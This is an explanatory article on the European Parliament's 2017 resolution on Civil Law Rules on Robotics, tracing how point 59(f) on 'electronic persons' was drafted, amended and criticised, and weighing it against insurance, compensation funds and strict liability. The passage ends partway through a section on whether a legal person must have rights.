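# The European Parliament's 2017 proposal on "electronic persons" in its resolution on Civil Law Rules on Robotics

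## What the Parliament adopted and how the wording changed

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose an EU law on who pays when a robot causes damage, and to study several possible schemes before drafting the law. One scheme would give the most sophisticated robots their own legal status as "electronic persons", so that the robot itself would owe compensation for damage it caused. The idea takes up one lettered point, 59(f), in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution of 68 paragraphs that also covers drones, care robots, data protection and employment.

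Commentators often call the resolution the Delvaux report, after Mady Delvaux of Luxembourg, a member of the Socialists and Democrats (S&D). She was the rapporteur for the Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI), which means she drafted the committee's report and steered it to a vote.

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU laws. Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, amend these proposals and vote on them. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) also lets Parliament, by a majority of all its members, ask the Commission for a proposal. The Commission may decline but must give its reasons (EU Reporter, *Robots and artificial intelligence*, 2017). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) listed the robotics file as a "legislative initiative report", which means that Parliament was asking for a proposal rather than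 making law.

### Persons, things and liability

Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, own assets, sue and be sued. Humans and companies have it. If a haulage company's lorry demolishes a garden wall, the wall's owner can sue the company, which pays out of its own funds; the shareholders ordinarily lose no more than they invested. That separation can make a company a liability shield, which lets the people behind it avoid paying. The shield has limits in the United States. *Legal Personhood for Models*, an essay on legal status for AI systems, mentions egregious misconduct as a ground for disregarding it.

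Anything that is not a person in this sense is a thing, and persons own things. Pizzetti (2025) describes this division as traditional in European law. A robot is a thing, so it cannot owe anyone anything, and a victim has to find a person who is liable.

The usual ways of holding someone liable differ in what the victim must prove. Under fault liability, the victim must prove that somebody was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim must prove only the damage and the causal link. Product liability applies this idea to producers. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985, a producer pays for damage from a defective product even if it took every care, but the victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

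Parliament doubted that these rules would be enough for robots that learn. In its recitals, the lettered reasons that precede the operative paragraphs, it argued that existing rules would not be enough to identify who should pay when a robot made autonomous decisions. Suppose a warehouse robot works out a new route by itself and runs into a visitor. The visitor may find that nobody was careless, and may be unable to show that the robot was defective when it left the factory. Lawyers call such a case a liability gap, and much of the later dispute was about whether robots create one.

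Parliament's list of characteristics for a "smart robot" included a body (at least a minor physical support), autonomy gained through sensors or data exchange, and the ability to adapt to surroundings. Learning from experience was optional. Consciousness was not on the list, and Parliament described a robot's autonomy as "of a purely technological nature". It set no test for which autonomous robots would count among the "most sophisticated" ones in 59(f).

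### From working group to plenary

JURI set up a working group on the law of robotics and artificial intelligence on 20 January 2015. The group included members of the committees for industry, the internal market and employment, and it consulted outside experts. The first full text, *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (Delvaux, 2016), came on 31 May 2016. Amendments followed in the autumn. Parltrack, a website that compiles parliamentary records, lists 926 for the whole file.

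The committee voted on 12 January 2017. The result was 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to *Robot kill switches & legal status* (MacSurfer, 2017), a reposted news item. The committee's text, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017), went to the full Parliament on 27 January. Members debated it on 15 February and adopted an amended version the next day.

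### How point 59(f) changed

In the May 2016 draft, the electronic person appeared in paragraph 31(f). The adopted version has the same basic structure, with only a few changes, all deliberate.

| | Draft 31(f), May 2016 | Adopted 59(f), February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | None given | "in the long run" |
| Which robots | "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" | The same |
| What the status brings | "specific rights and obligations", among them the duty to make good damage | Responsibility for making good damage |
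| Further use of electronic personality | Where robots take "smart autonomous decisions" or deal independently with third parties | "possibly", where robots take autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties |

The largest change was the removal of "rights". Delvaux's draft described something close to an ordinary legal person, with rights as well as obligations. Parliament kept the obligation to compensate for damage but dropped the express mention of rights. This left it unclear how an electronic person would pay, since 59(f) contains nothing on whether it could own assets. The compensation fund and insurance in the neighbouring points might have supplied the money, but Parliament did not make that connection explicit.

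The recitals changed in the same way. In the draft, Delvaux called for rules on how a machine could be held "partly or entirely" responsible for its acts, and described the question of robots' legal status as increasingly urgent. The adopted recital concerns the liability of "various actors", meaning manufacturers, operators, owners and users. Delvaux had also asked whether robots were natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects, or whether they needed a new category with its own rights and duties. Parliament kept the question of a new category but removed the list and the reference to rights and duties. In the clause on the shortcomings of existing law, she had written that traditional rules could not "activate a robot's liability". The final version refers instead to liability for damage that a robot causes.

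### Who answers for a robot that learns

Paragraph 56 concerns how to divide responsibility once the responsible parties are known. The draft version, paragraph 28, contained two rules: the greater a robot's autonomy or capacity to learn, the lower the responsibility of "other parties" should be, and the longer its "education" had lasted, the greater the responsibility of its "teacher" should be.

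If a nursing home had trained a care robot for a year, the draft would have reduced the maker's responsibility because the robot could learn by itself, and increased the nursing home's because of the training. Delvaux did not specify who would bear the responsibility that the maker no longer had. The phrase "other parties" suggests that she had the robot in mind, and an electronic person could have taken on that responsibility. Read together, draft paragraphs 28 and 31(f) form a coherent scheme in which the robot's responsibility rises as the humans' falls.

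Parliament broke that link by deleting the clause that lowered other parties' responsibility as a robot's autonomy increased. Under the adopted paragraph 56, greater autonomy and longer training both increase the responsibility of the robot's "trainer". Parliament also added that responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot, "at least at the present stage". Point 59(f) stayed in the resolution, but paragraph 56 no longer gave it a role in dividing responsibility.

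### The amendments in committee

Much of this retreat took place in JURI, and Delvaux took part in it. Her draft had called for strict liability as the general rule. In amendment 312 she instead asked the Commission to evaluate whether strict liability or a risk-management approach would be better. The risk-management approach places liability on whoever was best able to reduce the risk and deal with its effects, regardless of negligence. Her new wording became paragraph 53 of the resolution almost unchanged.

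The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), the first batch of committee amendments, includes a proposal from three members of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), Therese Comodini Cachia, Michał Boni and Tadeusz Zwiefka. They wanted a recital reporting the view of researchers and innovators that it might be too early for any liability framework for robots, and that such a framework could hinder innovation. The resolution has no such recital, though it contains repeated assurances about not stifling innovation.

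Delvaux's own amendment to 31(f), number 351, is harder to interpret. In Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)*, it opens with a new clause about updating the law once robots become more autonomous than anyone could reasonably predict at the time, followed by the original words on electronic persons. But Parltrack runs deleted and added words together without marking either. For example, it prints a sentence about "virtually unbounded prosperity" as part of her amendment 19, while Parliament's own document shows that the amendment was meant to delete that sentence. Amendment 351 may therefore have postponed the electronic person, or replaced it with a promise to revisit the law later. The new clause closely matches one in paragraph 25 of her draft, so she was probably moving an existing idea about the distant future into 31(f).

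The committee's compromise kept the proposed status of electronic persons but deferred it. Gènéthique's *European Parliament*, an article on a campaigning website, quotes compromise amendment 47, which JURI adopted on 12 January 2017, as beginning "On the longer term". The MacSurfer item on that day's vote still quoted the May 2016 draft, including its "specific rights and obligations", so it described a stronger proposal than the one the committee had approved.

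### The vote of 16 February 2017

The Polish-language minutes of the plenary sitting, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), show that the liberal group ALDE requested a separate vote on point 59(f). Such a request lets members reject one provision without rejecting the whole resolution. Point 59(f) stayed in the adopted text, but the next point, 59(g), on which both ALDE and the EPP had requested separate votes, did not.

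ALDE also requested a split vote on the words "at least at the present stage" in paragraph 56. Deleting them would have ruled out a robot's responsibility permanently. Parliament kept them too, so the resolution places responsibility on humans for now and leaves open whether robots could bear it later.

It is less clear how each member voted on 59(f), because the minutes list no recorded vote under that number. They do list one on two identical deletion amendments, 8 and 13, which came between paragraph 44 and the annex in the voting order. These may have been attempts to delete 59(f), but they are listed only by number.

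Official sources also give different counts for the final vote on the resolution. The European Parliament's French press release gives 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The same figures appear in EU Reporter, in Insurance Journal (2017) and in Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), in its online register of procedures, the Legislative Observatory, lists 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, and Parltrack repeats that count. The agreement among news outlets is weak evidence for the first count, because they may all have relied on the press release. The discrepancy has no legal consequence, because both counts exceed the 376 votes required for a majority of the 751 seats.

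The most bitter argument that day was about jobs. The plenary removed a passage on a possible basic income and a recital on the risk of large job losses and the idea of taxing robots' work. Delvaux complained afterwards that her colleagues had "refused to take account of possible negative consequences on the job market", Insurance Journal reported. The electronic persons proposal survived the vote, but Delvaux, its sponsor, seemed to care more about the provisions she lost.

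### What legal weight the text has

Parliament asked the Commission to consider creating electronic persons, but the resolution did not create them or require anyone to do so. The request is in paragraph 59, which concerns an impact assessment, the study of likely effects that the Commission carries out before it proposes a law. Parliament asked the Commission to consider "all possible legal solutions, such as" those in points (a) to (f). The list puts compulsory insurance, compensation funds, limited liability for those who pay into a fund and a public register of robots before the electronic person, but Parliament did not rank the options.

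Members still interpreted the wording differently. In the explanations of vote recorded in the European Parliament's *Civielrechtelijke bepalingen over robotica* (2017), the Latvian Social Democrat Andrejs Mamikins described electronic personality as a possibility for the impact assessment to cover, useful for compensating victims when human responsibility could not be fully established. Branislav Škripek, a Slovak conservative, objected that human rights belong only to humans and that giving them to artificial intelligence was against the natural order. Mamikins was closer to the text, because 59(f) no longer mentioned rights, as the May 2016 draft had done. But it still used the word "person", which was enough to sustain Škripek's objection.

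The annex is a better guide to the law that Parliament requested, because paragraph 65 asked for a directive following the annex's recommendations. On liability, these include an obligatory insurance scheme, which could require producers to take out insurance, and a fund to compensate victims where no insurance exists. The Commission was to evaluate whether strict liability or the risk-management approach should apply. Except in cases of damage to property, the law was not to restrict the kind or amount of compensation solely because a non-human agent had caused the harm. Parliament also wanted a register of advanced robots, and access to source code when investigators needed it after an accident.

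These recommendations do not mention electronic persons. The annex's code of conduct for robotics research instead states that the code should treat "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents". Delvaux's draft of May 2016 already contained that sentence, and its annex also left out electronic persons. Even at its most ambitious, her proposal listed the new status as an option to study, not as a requirement for the law.

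## What the drafters wanted and how the scheme would work

Parliament gave its reasons for new liability rules in recitals AB to AI of the resolution. They include the best argument for giving robots the status of electronic persons, which is that some people harmed by robots would otherwise have nobody to claim compensation from. But the recitals do not mention that status, and they support most of the other options in paragraph 59 just as well.

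### The liability gap

According to recital AD of the European Parliament's resolution, existing law holds someone liable for harm caused by a robot if two conditions are met. The victim must be able to trace the robot's behaviour to a particular human, such as the manufacturer, operator, owner or user, and that person must have been able to foresee and avoid it. Both conditions are usually met when a conventional factory arm hits a worker, because someone programmed the movement or failed to fence off the arm.

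A robot that learns may meet neither condition. If a warehouse robot runs into a visitor on a route it worked out for itself, the manufacturer and the warehouse operator can each reply that they could not have foreseen the route.

Parliament expected product liability to fall short too. In recital AH it argued that the 1985 directive covers only manufacturing defects. The robot learned its route after the manufacturer sold it, so a bad route would not count as one. Parliament read the directive narrowly. The directive treats a product as defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that can include a badly designed product.

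Andrea Bertolini, a private-law researcher at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, had identified a further obstacle in a chapter of *Upcoming Issues of EU Law* (Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2014), a collection of papers that JURI had requested. The directive lets a producer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available when the product went on sale. Bertolini thought some robots' behaviour might have effects unforeseeable enough for this defence to succeed.

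Parliament saw a similar problem in contract law, where machines might choose their counterparties, negotiate terms and conclude agreements. That probably explains why 59(f) also mentions robots that deal independently with third parties.

The argument is weakest at recital AD, where Parliament accepted that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. If the law makes an owner pay for any damage the robot causes, it does not matter that the robot was unpredictable. The May 2016 draft gave examples of when strict liability might apply, such as under a law that classed the robot as a dangerous object, but Parliament removed them. The recitals show that some victims might go unpaid under fault and product liability, but not that making the robot itself liable is the only way to compensate them.

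In an undated article, *Standardising the Rights of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, Delvaux wrote that as robots become more autonomous, the link between a user's command and a robot's behaviour becomes harder to establish, "but this connection always exists". On that view, the gap is mainly a problem of proof.

### What Delvaux wanted from the status

Delvaux consistently described the electronic person as something for later. In July 2016 she told Weng (2016), in *A European perspective on robot law*, that more pressing matters such as self-driving cars and drones should be regulated first. An "e-personality", her usual term, could be an option in a second step, at least for robots with more advanced, self-learning AI. That October, in Robohub's *The Robot Economy* (2016), she said that many of the liability issues were not yet urgent but might be in 10 to 15 years. On the day of the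 committee vote in January 2017, EU Reporter's *Rise of the #robots* quoted her as proposing a limited e-personality "at least where compensation is concerned", while adding that it was "not for tomorrow".

Her account of the status's purpose changed more than her account of its timing. In July 2016 she focused on the owner, asking whether the owner of a smart robot should still be liable for the damage it caused. By April 2018 she was emphasising the victim. She told Leaders League, in *There is no way a robot should be treated like a human* (2018), that the status would work "a little bit like the legal personality of companies" and could be used to raise a fund for victims if a robot's autonomy meant that nobody could be liable for an accident.

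The first scheme might relieve an owner who would otherwise have to pay, while the second applies only when there is nobody else to pay. Paragraph 59(f) fits either, because it describes electronic persons as responsible for "any damage they may cause", without limiting this to cases where no human is liable.

The status was not Delvaux's first choice. She told Leaders League that her favourite option so far was the risk-management approach with mandatory insurance. When she opened the plenary debate on 15 February 2017, she offered members two options, strict liability and risk management, and did not argue for electronic persons. She said the essential thing was that somebody should make good the damage (European Parliament, *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok (vita)*, 2017).

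She was less clear about how her two options differed. In January 2017 she said that strict liability would fall on the manufacturer because it was best placed to limit the damage, and that the alternative meant testing for risks beforehand and sharing compensation among everyone involved. In 2018 she defined that alternative, risk management, in almost the same terms as strict liability, by who was best placed to prevent the risk. In practice, both options might often lead to the same defendant. Either way, a human or a company would pay, and the victim would not have to prove negligence.

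### RoboLaw, Bertolini and Bensoussan

Delvaux named Bertolini and Alain Bensoussan, a Paris technology lawyer, as experts who had proposed the idea. She told Weng that the results of RoboLaw, a research project, "laid the cornerstone of our work". RoboLaw began in 2012 with a budget of €1.9 million, of which the European Commission paid €1.4 million, according to Robohub's *Robot jurisprudence* (2014). Its researchers presented their guidelines at the Parliament on 24 September 2014, and Delvaux said she learned of the project at a workshop that autumn.

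RoboLaw's method was very different from that of the resolution. The researchers decided against treating robots as a single category and studied each kind of application separately, as Robohub's *RoboLaw why and how to regulate robotics* explains. Bertolini followed this approach in his chapter for the JURI workshop:

- For driverless vehicles, he suggested compulsory insurance or a fund, and considered exempting producers whose vehicles met certified safety standards.
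- For robotic prostheses, he preferred a no-fault fund, to which producers would contribute through a tax or a share of the sale price. Wearers would not have to prove a defect, but could not sue the producer.
- For surgical robots, a patient could sue the surgeon for malpractice or the hospital for a machine failure, and the hospital could then recover its costs from the producer.

He raised legal personhood only for personal care robots, and then only as a possible solution "in some cases". Somebody would provide the robot with capital to meet its obligations and pay for any damage. Customers would pay the robot for its services. Part of that income could go to the owner as a dividend, and the rest could cover claims. Owners might divide the robot into shares to make it easier to sell. The robot could also enter into transactions for which it had express authorisation.

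Bertolini compared this to the creation of corporations and said openly that its purpose was "shielding the humans behind the robot". He worried that uncertain and potentially unlimited liability would discourage firms from developing useful machines. The person who supplied the capital would still bear the cost of the damage, but would know in advance how much they could lose. The argument did not require a belief that robots have minds. Bertolini repeated this point in a later co-written paper, saying that the status implied neither animacy nor moral standing. He also conceded in 2014 that insurance could achieve some of the same results.

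In Robohub's *The legal issues of robotics*, he described the problem differently from Parliament. He wrote that closer cooperation between humans and machines could make several sets of liability rules overlap, which would lead to uncertainty, more litigation and difficulty in insuring new products. In such cases, the victim may have too many possible defendants, each blaming the others. An electronic person could simplify the dispute by giving the victim one defendant, but so could a rule that made the operator pay first.

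Bensoussan's proposal was broader. In a 2013 article on the website of the law firm Lexing, he called for a "robot person" alongside humans and companies. Each intelligent robot working among the public would have an identity number modelled on French social security numbers, which begin with 1 for men and 2 for women, and a robot's number would begin with 3. A civil register would link the robot to the human responsible for it. The robot would also have its own capital, scaled to the risks it posed, and a guarantee fund or bank guarantee could further protect victims.

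Bensoussan (2015) told the legal journal *Recueil Dalloz*, in *Droit des robots*, that existing law could handle most robots in use, and he did not think these needed a legal status of their own yet. For the harder cases he suggested liability "in cascade". The AI supplier would be liable first, then the user, because the robot learns from use, and finally the owner. The manufacturer would remain liable for safety defects. In *Réflexions sur la personne robot* (2018), published in *Planète Robots*, he denied that the status was meant to relieve manufacturers of responsibility, and his cascade supports this. He went further than Delvaux by basing the status on the robot's freedom to make decisions. In another article that year, Bensoussan (2018) called for robots to be "subjects of law".

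Delvaux's 2018 summary made the two men's ideas sound more alike and more modest than they were. Both wanted the robot to have its own money, but neither restricted the idea to accidents for which nobody else was liable, the restriction she emphasised. They differed on how much the scheme should protect the people behind the robot, and Parliament did not settle that question.

### Insurance, fund, limited liability and register

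Points 59(a) to (e) are separate options for the Commission to study, but together they form a fairly complete compensation scheme.

Under point (a), producers or owners of certain categories of robot would have to insure them against the damage they might cause, as car owners already do. Parliament said that, unlike car insurance, which covers human acts and failures, robot insurance would have to take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible. Delvaux suggested in January 2017 that the obligation should apply at least to big robots.

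If there was no insurance cover, a compensation fund would pay. Point (d) left open whether there should be one fund for all smart robots or one for each category, and whether contributors should pay once when the robot went on sale or regularly during its lifetime. A general fund would be larger and better able to cover a year of unusually high claims, but makers of robot lawnmowers might end up subsidising makers of surgical robots. Funds for each category would match contributions more closely to risk, though a small one could run out of money after a single serious accident.

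Point (c) gave manufacturers, programmers, owners and users an incentive to take part. Their liability could be limited if they contributed to a fund or jointly took out insurance. Bertolini had already pointed out in his 2014 chapter that a high liability ceiling does little to reassure producers, while a low one leaves victims without full compensation.

Finally, point (e) provided for a public EU register. Each robot would have a number linking it to its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could find out who had contributed to the fund and what limits applied to claims for property damage. An accident victim could use the register to find out where to send a claim.

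In her draft report, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, Delvaux (2016) described a more ambitious fund, which could also make investments and receive donations or payments for the robot's services. This resembled Bertolini's robot with its own income. Parliament deleted the passage but left the start of the sentence, so point (b) now provides that the fund would "not only" guarantee compensation for uninsured damage, without mentioning any other purpose.

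The second change could matter more to victims. In her draft, Delvaux limited claims for property damage to the amount in the fund but stated that other types of damage would have no such limit, so someone who lost a leg could claim in full. The final point (c) offers limited liability without this distinction. The distinction survives indirectly in point (e), which refers to limits on property claims, and in paragraph 52. Like the annex, that paragraph rules out restrictions on other claims only where their "sole grounds" are that a non-human agent caused the damage. Under this wording, unlike the draft's, a manufacturer could argue that a ceiling on injury claims was based on its contribution to the fund instead.

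The Oxford Martin School, a research institute at the University of Oxford, commented that the insurance scheme might work but passed much of the responsibility to insurers, who were already worried about correlated risks from autonomous cars. If thousands of cars run the same software, one error can produce thousands of claims at once, whereas ordinary car accidents are mostly independent. The school still thought insurance might create better incentives for safety work than compensation alone.

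### What an electronic person would add

None of the first five points requires the robot to be a legal person. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, strongly supported compulsory insurance and a fund for accidents involving uninsured or untraced robots. But it rejected legal personality for robots, at least for the next 10 to 15 years. It argued that the law on motor and aviation accidents already showed how to separate a victim's insurance protection from the question of who was liable.

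That separation is essential, because ordinary liability insurance pays only when the insured person is liable. If a robot's owner has done nothing wrong and no strict liability rule applies, the owner's insurer owes nothing, and even compulsory insurance leaves the victim uncompensated. Making the robot an electronic person could help, because if the robot itself owed the compensation, its insurer would have to pay. This is the best argument for adding point (f) to the other five.

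But there are simpler ways to get the same result. Lawmakers could make the owner or operator strictly liable, or require insurance that pays for any damage the robot causes, regardless of fault. Bertolini described a version of this insurance for driverless cars, where the victim would only have to prove that the car was involved in the accident.

An electronic person could also be a party to contracts and hold assets separately from its owner, which would keep those assets available to victims if the owner went bankrupt. It would need its own money and somebody to act for it in court, but Parliament provided for neither. Parliament had removed the robot's income from the draft, and under point (d) the funds would belong to whole categories of robots or to all robots together. The register's link between "a robot and its fund" suggests a more individual arrangement, but Parliament did not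 make the robot the fund's owner.

### An invented example

The following accident and its figures are invented. A delivery robot has taught itself a shortcut across a station forecourt, where it knocks down an amateur cellist. The damages are €600,000 for her injuries and €150,000 for her ruined cello, or €750,000 in total. The robot's insurance covers up to €500,000 per accident, whether or not anyone was at fault. A fund holds €200,000 for this robot and pays on top of any insurance. The example ignores legal costs and statutory thresholds, and assumes that the operator can pay what it owes.

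| Arrangement | She can prove the operator was careless | She cannot prove fault or a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | Operator pays €750,000 | Nobody pays |
| Insurance and fund, operator fully liable for the rest | Insurer €500,000, fund €200,000, operator €50,000 | Insurer €500,000, fund €200,000; €50,000 unpaid |
| Insurance and fund, operator's liability limited to those sums | Insurer €500,000, fund €200,000; €50,000 unpaid | The same |
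| Electronic person holding only the fund, operator still liable | Robot €200,000, operator €550,000 | Robot €200,000; €550,000 unpaid |
| Electronic person holding only the fund, operator no longer liable | Robot €200,000; €550,000 unpaid | The same |

If the cellist cannot prove fault or a defect, the electronic person would leave her €200,000 better off. Delvaux had this kind of case in mind in 2018. Insurance and the fund would leave her €700,000 better off without any new legal status, and giving the electronic person the same insurance would only raise the €200,000 to €700,000.

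If she can prove that the operator was careless, the new status costs her nothing as long as the operator remains liable alongside the robot, but it costs her €550,000 if the robot's liability replaces the operator's. Parliament did not specify which it meant. Critics who called the status a liability shield had in mind a robot whose liability replaces the operator's.

The change to point (c) affects the third row. Under Delvaux's draft, if the fund paid for the cello first, the unpaid €50,000 would be compensation for injury, so a careless operator would still owe it. Under the final wording, the operator could argue that it owed nothing beyond what the insurance and the fund paid.

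Delvaux's preferred approach would make the cellist's task easier. A court would ask who had been best placed to prevent the accident. That might be the operator, which could have barred the robot from the forecourt. If so, the operator would owe the full €750,000 in both columns, and its insurer would pay the first €500,000.

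## Why experts opposed it, and the replies

Most critics of the electronic person agreed with Parliament that the EU needed rules on damage caused by robots, but they objected to making the robot itself liable. Some of the earliest criticism came from Nathalie Nevejans, a lecturer in law at the University of Artois in France, whom the JURI committee had commissioned to assess Delvaux's draft. She completed her study, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, in October 2016, three months before the committee voted. Nevejans (2016) praised the attempt to write liability rules for autonomous robots but called the idea of giving them legal personality "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate".

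In March 2018 Nevejans wrote an open letter to the European Commission with the same message, according to *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a RENFORCE Blog post by a researcher at Utrecht University. Gizmodo reported that the letter became public in April with more than 150 signatories from 14 countries. It had 162 signatories when Delvaux answered it on 13 April and 257 by 8 June. The letter brought the argument many supporters, but Nevejans also wrote the study, so the two are not independent assessments.

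### Whether victims would have nobody to sue

Parliament was worried about robots whose behaviour nobody could have foreseen. Nevejans replied that somebody would usually be liable. A producer would be liable under the 1985 Product Liability Directive if it gave customers too little warning of the dangers or fitted inadequate safety systems. She thought some damage arising from a robot's new abilities could also count as a defect, whereas Parliament took the directive to cover only manufacturing defects. If a robot ran open-source software and a new application led to damage, the application's programmer would in principle be liable. If the robot did harm during use or while still learning, the user or owner should be liable, so the visitor hit by a self-taught warehouse robot would have a claim against the warehouse.

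Nevejans conceded that learning robots could make it harder to establish what caused the damage. Even under strict liability, she expected the question of who should ultimately pay to "remain tricky", and she wrote that whole chapters of civil liability law might need rethinking. She therefore accepted much of Parliament's account of the problem but wanted a different solution, in which a human would always be liable and insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, would ensure that the victim was paid.

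The open letter's signatories were less guarded. They argued that the proposal rested on the false premise that nobody could prove liability for damage caused by autonomous robots. In the full text, which appears in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, they attributed this mistake to an exaggerated view of the most advanced robots, a superficial understanding of self-learning, and probably to science fiction and sensational news. The premise was close to Parliament's argument in recital AF that traditional rules could not be used to identify who should pay when a robot took autonomous decisions. But the signatories did not address the difficulties of proof that Nevejans had conceded in her study.

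Delvaux replied in a press release, which Hansens summarised in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*. She said that Parliament had asked the Commission only to study the implications of a legal status, that the signatories had read only part of her report, and that she had personally preferred the risk-management approach. The signatories' criticism surprised her all the more because some of them had contributed to the preparatory work. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* supports her on the main point, describing the report as an attempt to start a discussion of liability, not an endorsement of electronic persons.

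She is right about the text, but her answer does not address the objection. A study can start from a mistaken premise, and in the answer Hansens reported, she did not identify an accident that would leave a victim with nobody to sue.

Researchers at Utrecht discussed the letter at a seminar on 28 May 2018. Roeland de Bruijn and Madeleine de Cock Buning suggested that it was still possible to trace the human involvement in what robots did. Writing on the RENFORCE Blog, one participant also questioned Parliament's definition of autonomy as the ability to take and implement decisions "independently of external control or influence". The participant argued that even the Game of Life, a program in which cells on a grid live or die by a few fixed rules, could be said to take decisions, and that somebody has to build every robot. The participant signed the letter after the seminar, having concluded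 that Parliament should have drafted 59(f) more cautiously and based it on more thorough studies.

The argument that Parliament overrated robots depended on the technology of the time and is weaker now. In *Beyond Personhood*, Baeyaert (2025) noted that AI systems increasingly perform tasks such as algorithmic trading, radiological diagnosis and autonomous navigation, and that some produce results their developers did not foresee. Baeyaert argued that strict, vicarious and product liability can deal with harm from AI without making it a legal person. (Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrong, as employers do for employees.) But these liability rules often assume a clear chain of causation and an identifiable defendant, and there may be neither when many parties contribute to a system.

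If different firms supply a robot's software, sensors and training data, a victim could claim against an electronic person without finding out which firm was responsible. A rule that made the operator pay first would have the same benefit. Under either approach, the victim would have to prove that the robot caused the damage.

### Whether the status would protect makers and owners

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant set out the liability-shield objection in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They accepted that lawmakers could make a robot a legal person, but thought this would more probably harm than serve the people whom the law already protects. They argued that people would use robots to escape the consequences of their own conduct if the law allowed it. A company planning something legally risky could have a robot do it, and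 anyone harmed would then have a claim only against the robot.

The main example Bryson, Diamantis and Grant gave was the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to control the world tin market. The council had its own legal personality and ran up debts in its own name. When the price of tin collapsed, it could not pay them. Its creditors turned to the member states, but the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, found no rule that made the members liable. The judges had no precedent for such an entity, and the three feared that electronic persons would put courts in the same position.

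Company law has a partial remedy called piercing the veil, in which a court disregards the separate legal person and makes the people behind it pay. Courts use it sparingly. The three authors quoted the American scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who likened it to lightning because it is "rare, severe, and unprincipled". The three authors added that it works only if there is somebody behind the legal person. An advanced robot might have no human directing it once in operation, so a court might find nobody to hold responsible.

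*Walkovszky v. Carlton*, which New York's highest court decided in 1966, shows how an owner can divide a business to limit what victims recover. A taxi had hit and severely injured John Walkovszky. The company that owned it had only two cabs and carried the minimum liability insurance the law required, $10,000. Carlton was a shareholder in ten such companies, which Walkovszky said were really a single business. Walkovszky sued him personally, arguing that the arrangement defrauded the people the cabs might injure.

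The majority found the complaint against Carlton insufficient because people may form companies to limit their liability, and Walkovszky had not alleged that Carlton was running the business in his personal capacity. It added that if $10,000 was too little, the legislature should require more. Judge Kenneth Keating dissented, arguing that shareholders who deliberately gave a company too little money for the foreseeable risks of its business should be personally liable. The court allowed Walkovszky to amend his complaint, and the courts later found it sufficient. His chance of collecting from Carlton personally therefore depended on years of litigation over how Carlton had run the companies.

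If each robot were an electronic person, the owner of ten delivery robots could split liability among ten separate debtors, each with its own small fund. The owner could do much the same today by putting each robot in its own company, so the danger is not unique to electronic persons. A company, however, comes with directors, accounts, insolvency rules and case law on when shareholders must pay its debts. Apart from a public register, Parliament proposed nothing comparable for robots.

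Defenders of the status can reply that lawmakers could require each electronic person to hold a minimum amount of capital and carry insurance, and could let courts pursue owners who left it short of money. But such safeguards can fall short. In *Walkovszky*, the cab company met the insurance requirement, but the requirement was too low. Capital can also run out. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant noted that money can leave a robot's account as easily as it enters, and that the other sanctions available against an insolvent human, from an apology to prison, would be useless against a robot.

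If lawmakers set capital and insurance requirements high enough to cover any likely accident, those requirements would protect the victim, but the law could impose them directly on the owner. Electronic personhood would add only a single defendant and a fund separate from the owner's assets. If the requirements were lower, the owner would save money and the victim could bear the shortfall.

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and civil society organisations, opposed any form of legal personality for robots or AI in *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), an opinion adopted by 159 votes to 3 with 14 abstentions. It argued that legal personality would weaken the preventive effect of liability law and create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the cost. The EESC repeated the objection in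 a position paper (EESC, 2019), warning that legal personality would "hollow out" that preventive effect.

If the operator of the robot that injured the cellist must pay for the damage, the operator has a reason to keep the robot off crowded forecourts. Much of that reason disappears if the robot's fund pays and the operator's contributions stay the same however many accidents there are. Insurers and fund managers could restore it by charging careless operators more. The EESC's objection also applies to the limited liability in point 59(c), which requires no electronic person, because moral hazard comes from limiting what humans pay, whether or not the robot has legal status.

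Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal who had written the industry committee's opinion on the proposal, said in the European Parliament debate of 15 February 2017 that people could not be active and empowered if lawmakers shifted "all the responsibility onto robots or manufacturers". She objected to strict liability as well as electronic personality, and she wanted the law to leave room for risk-taking investment. Nevejans, by contrast, was interested in strict liability as an alternative to robot personality. Lawmakers could answer Kallas's concern about users' responsibility by keeping careless users liable alongside the robot.

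Baeyaert proposed a compromise in which the law would give AI limited recognition in certain contexts but leave ultimate liability with humans. The aim was to stop developers from blaming the AI and neglecting its design, testing and oversight. In the cellist's accident, a careless operator would still owe whatever the robot could not pay. This answers the objection that the status would shield people from liability, but it also removes the cap on the owner's losses, and that cap was Bertolini's main reason for creating the status.

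### Whether a legal person must have rights

The signatories of the open letter also argued that no existing model of legal personality, whether that of a human being, a company or a trust, would suit a robot. Euronews (2018) quoted them as calling the creation of an electronic person "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

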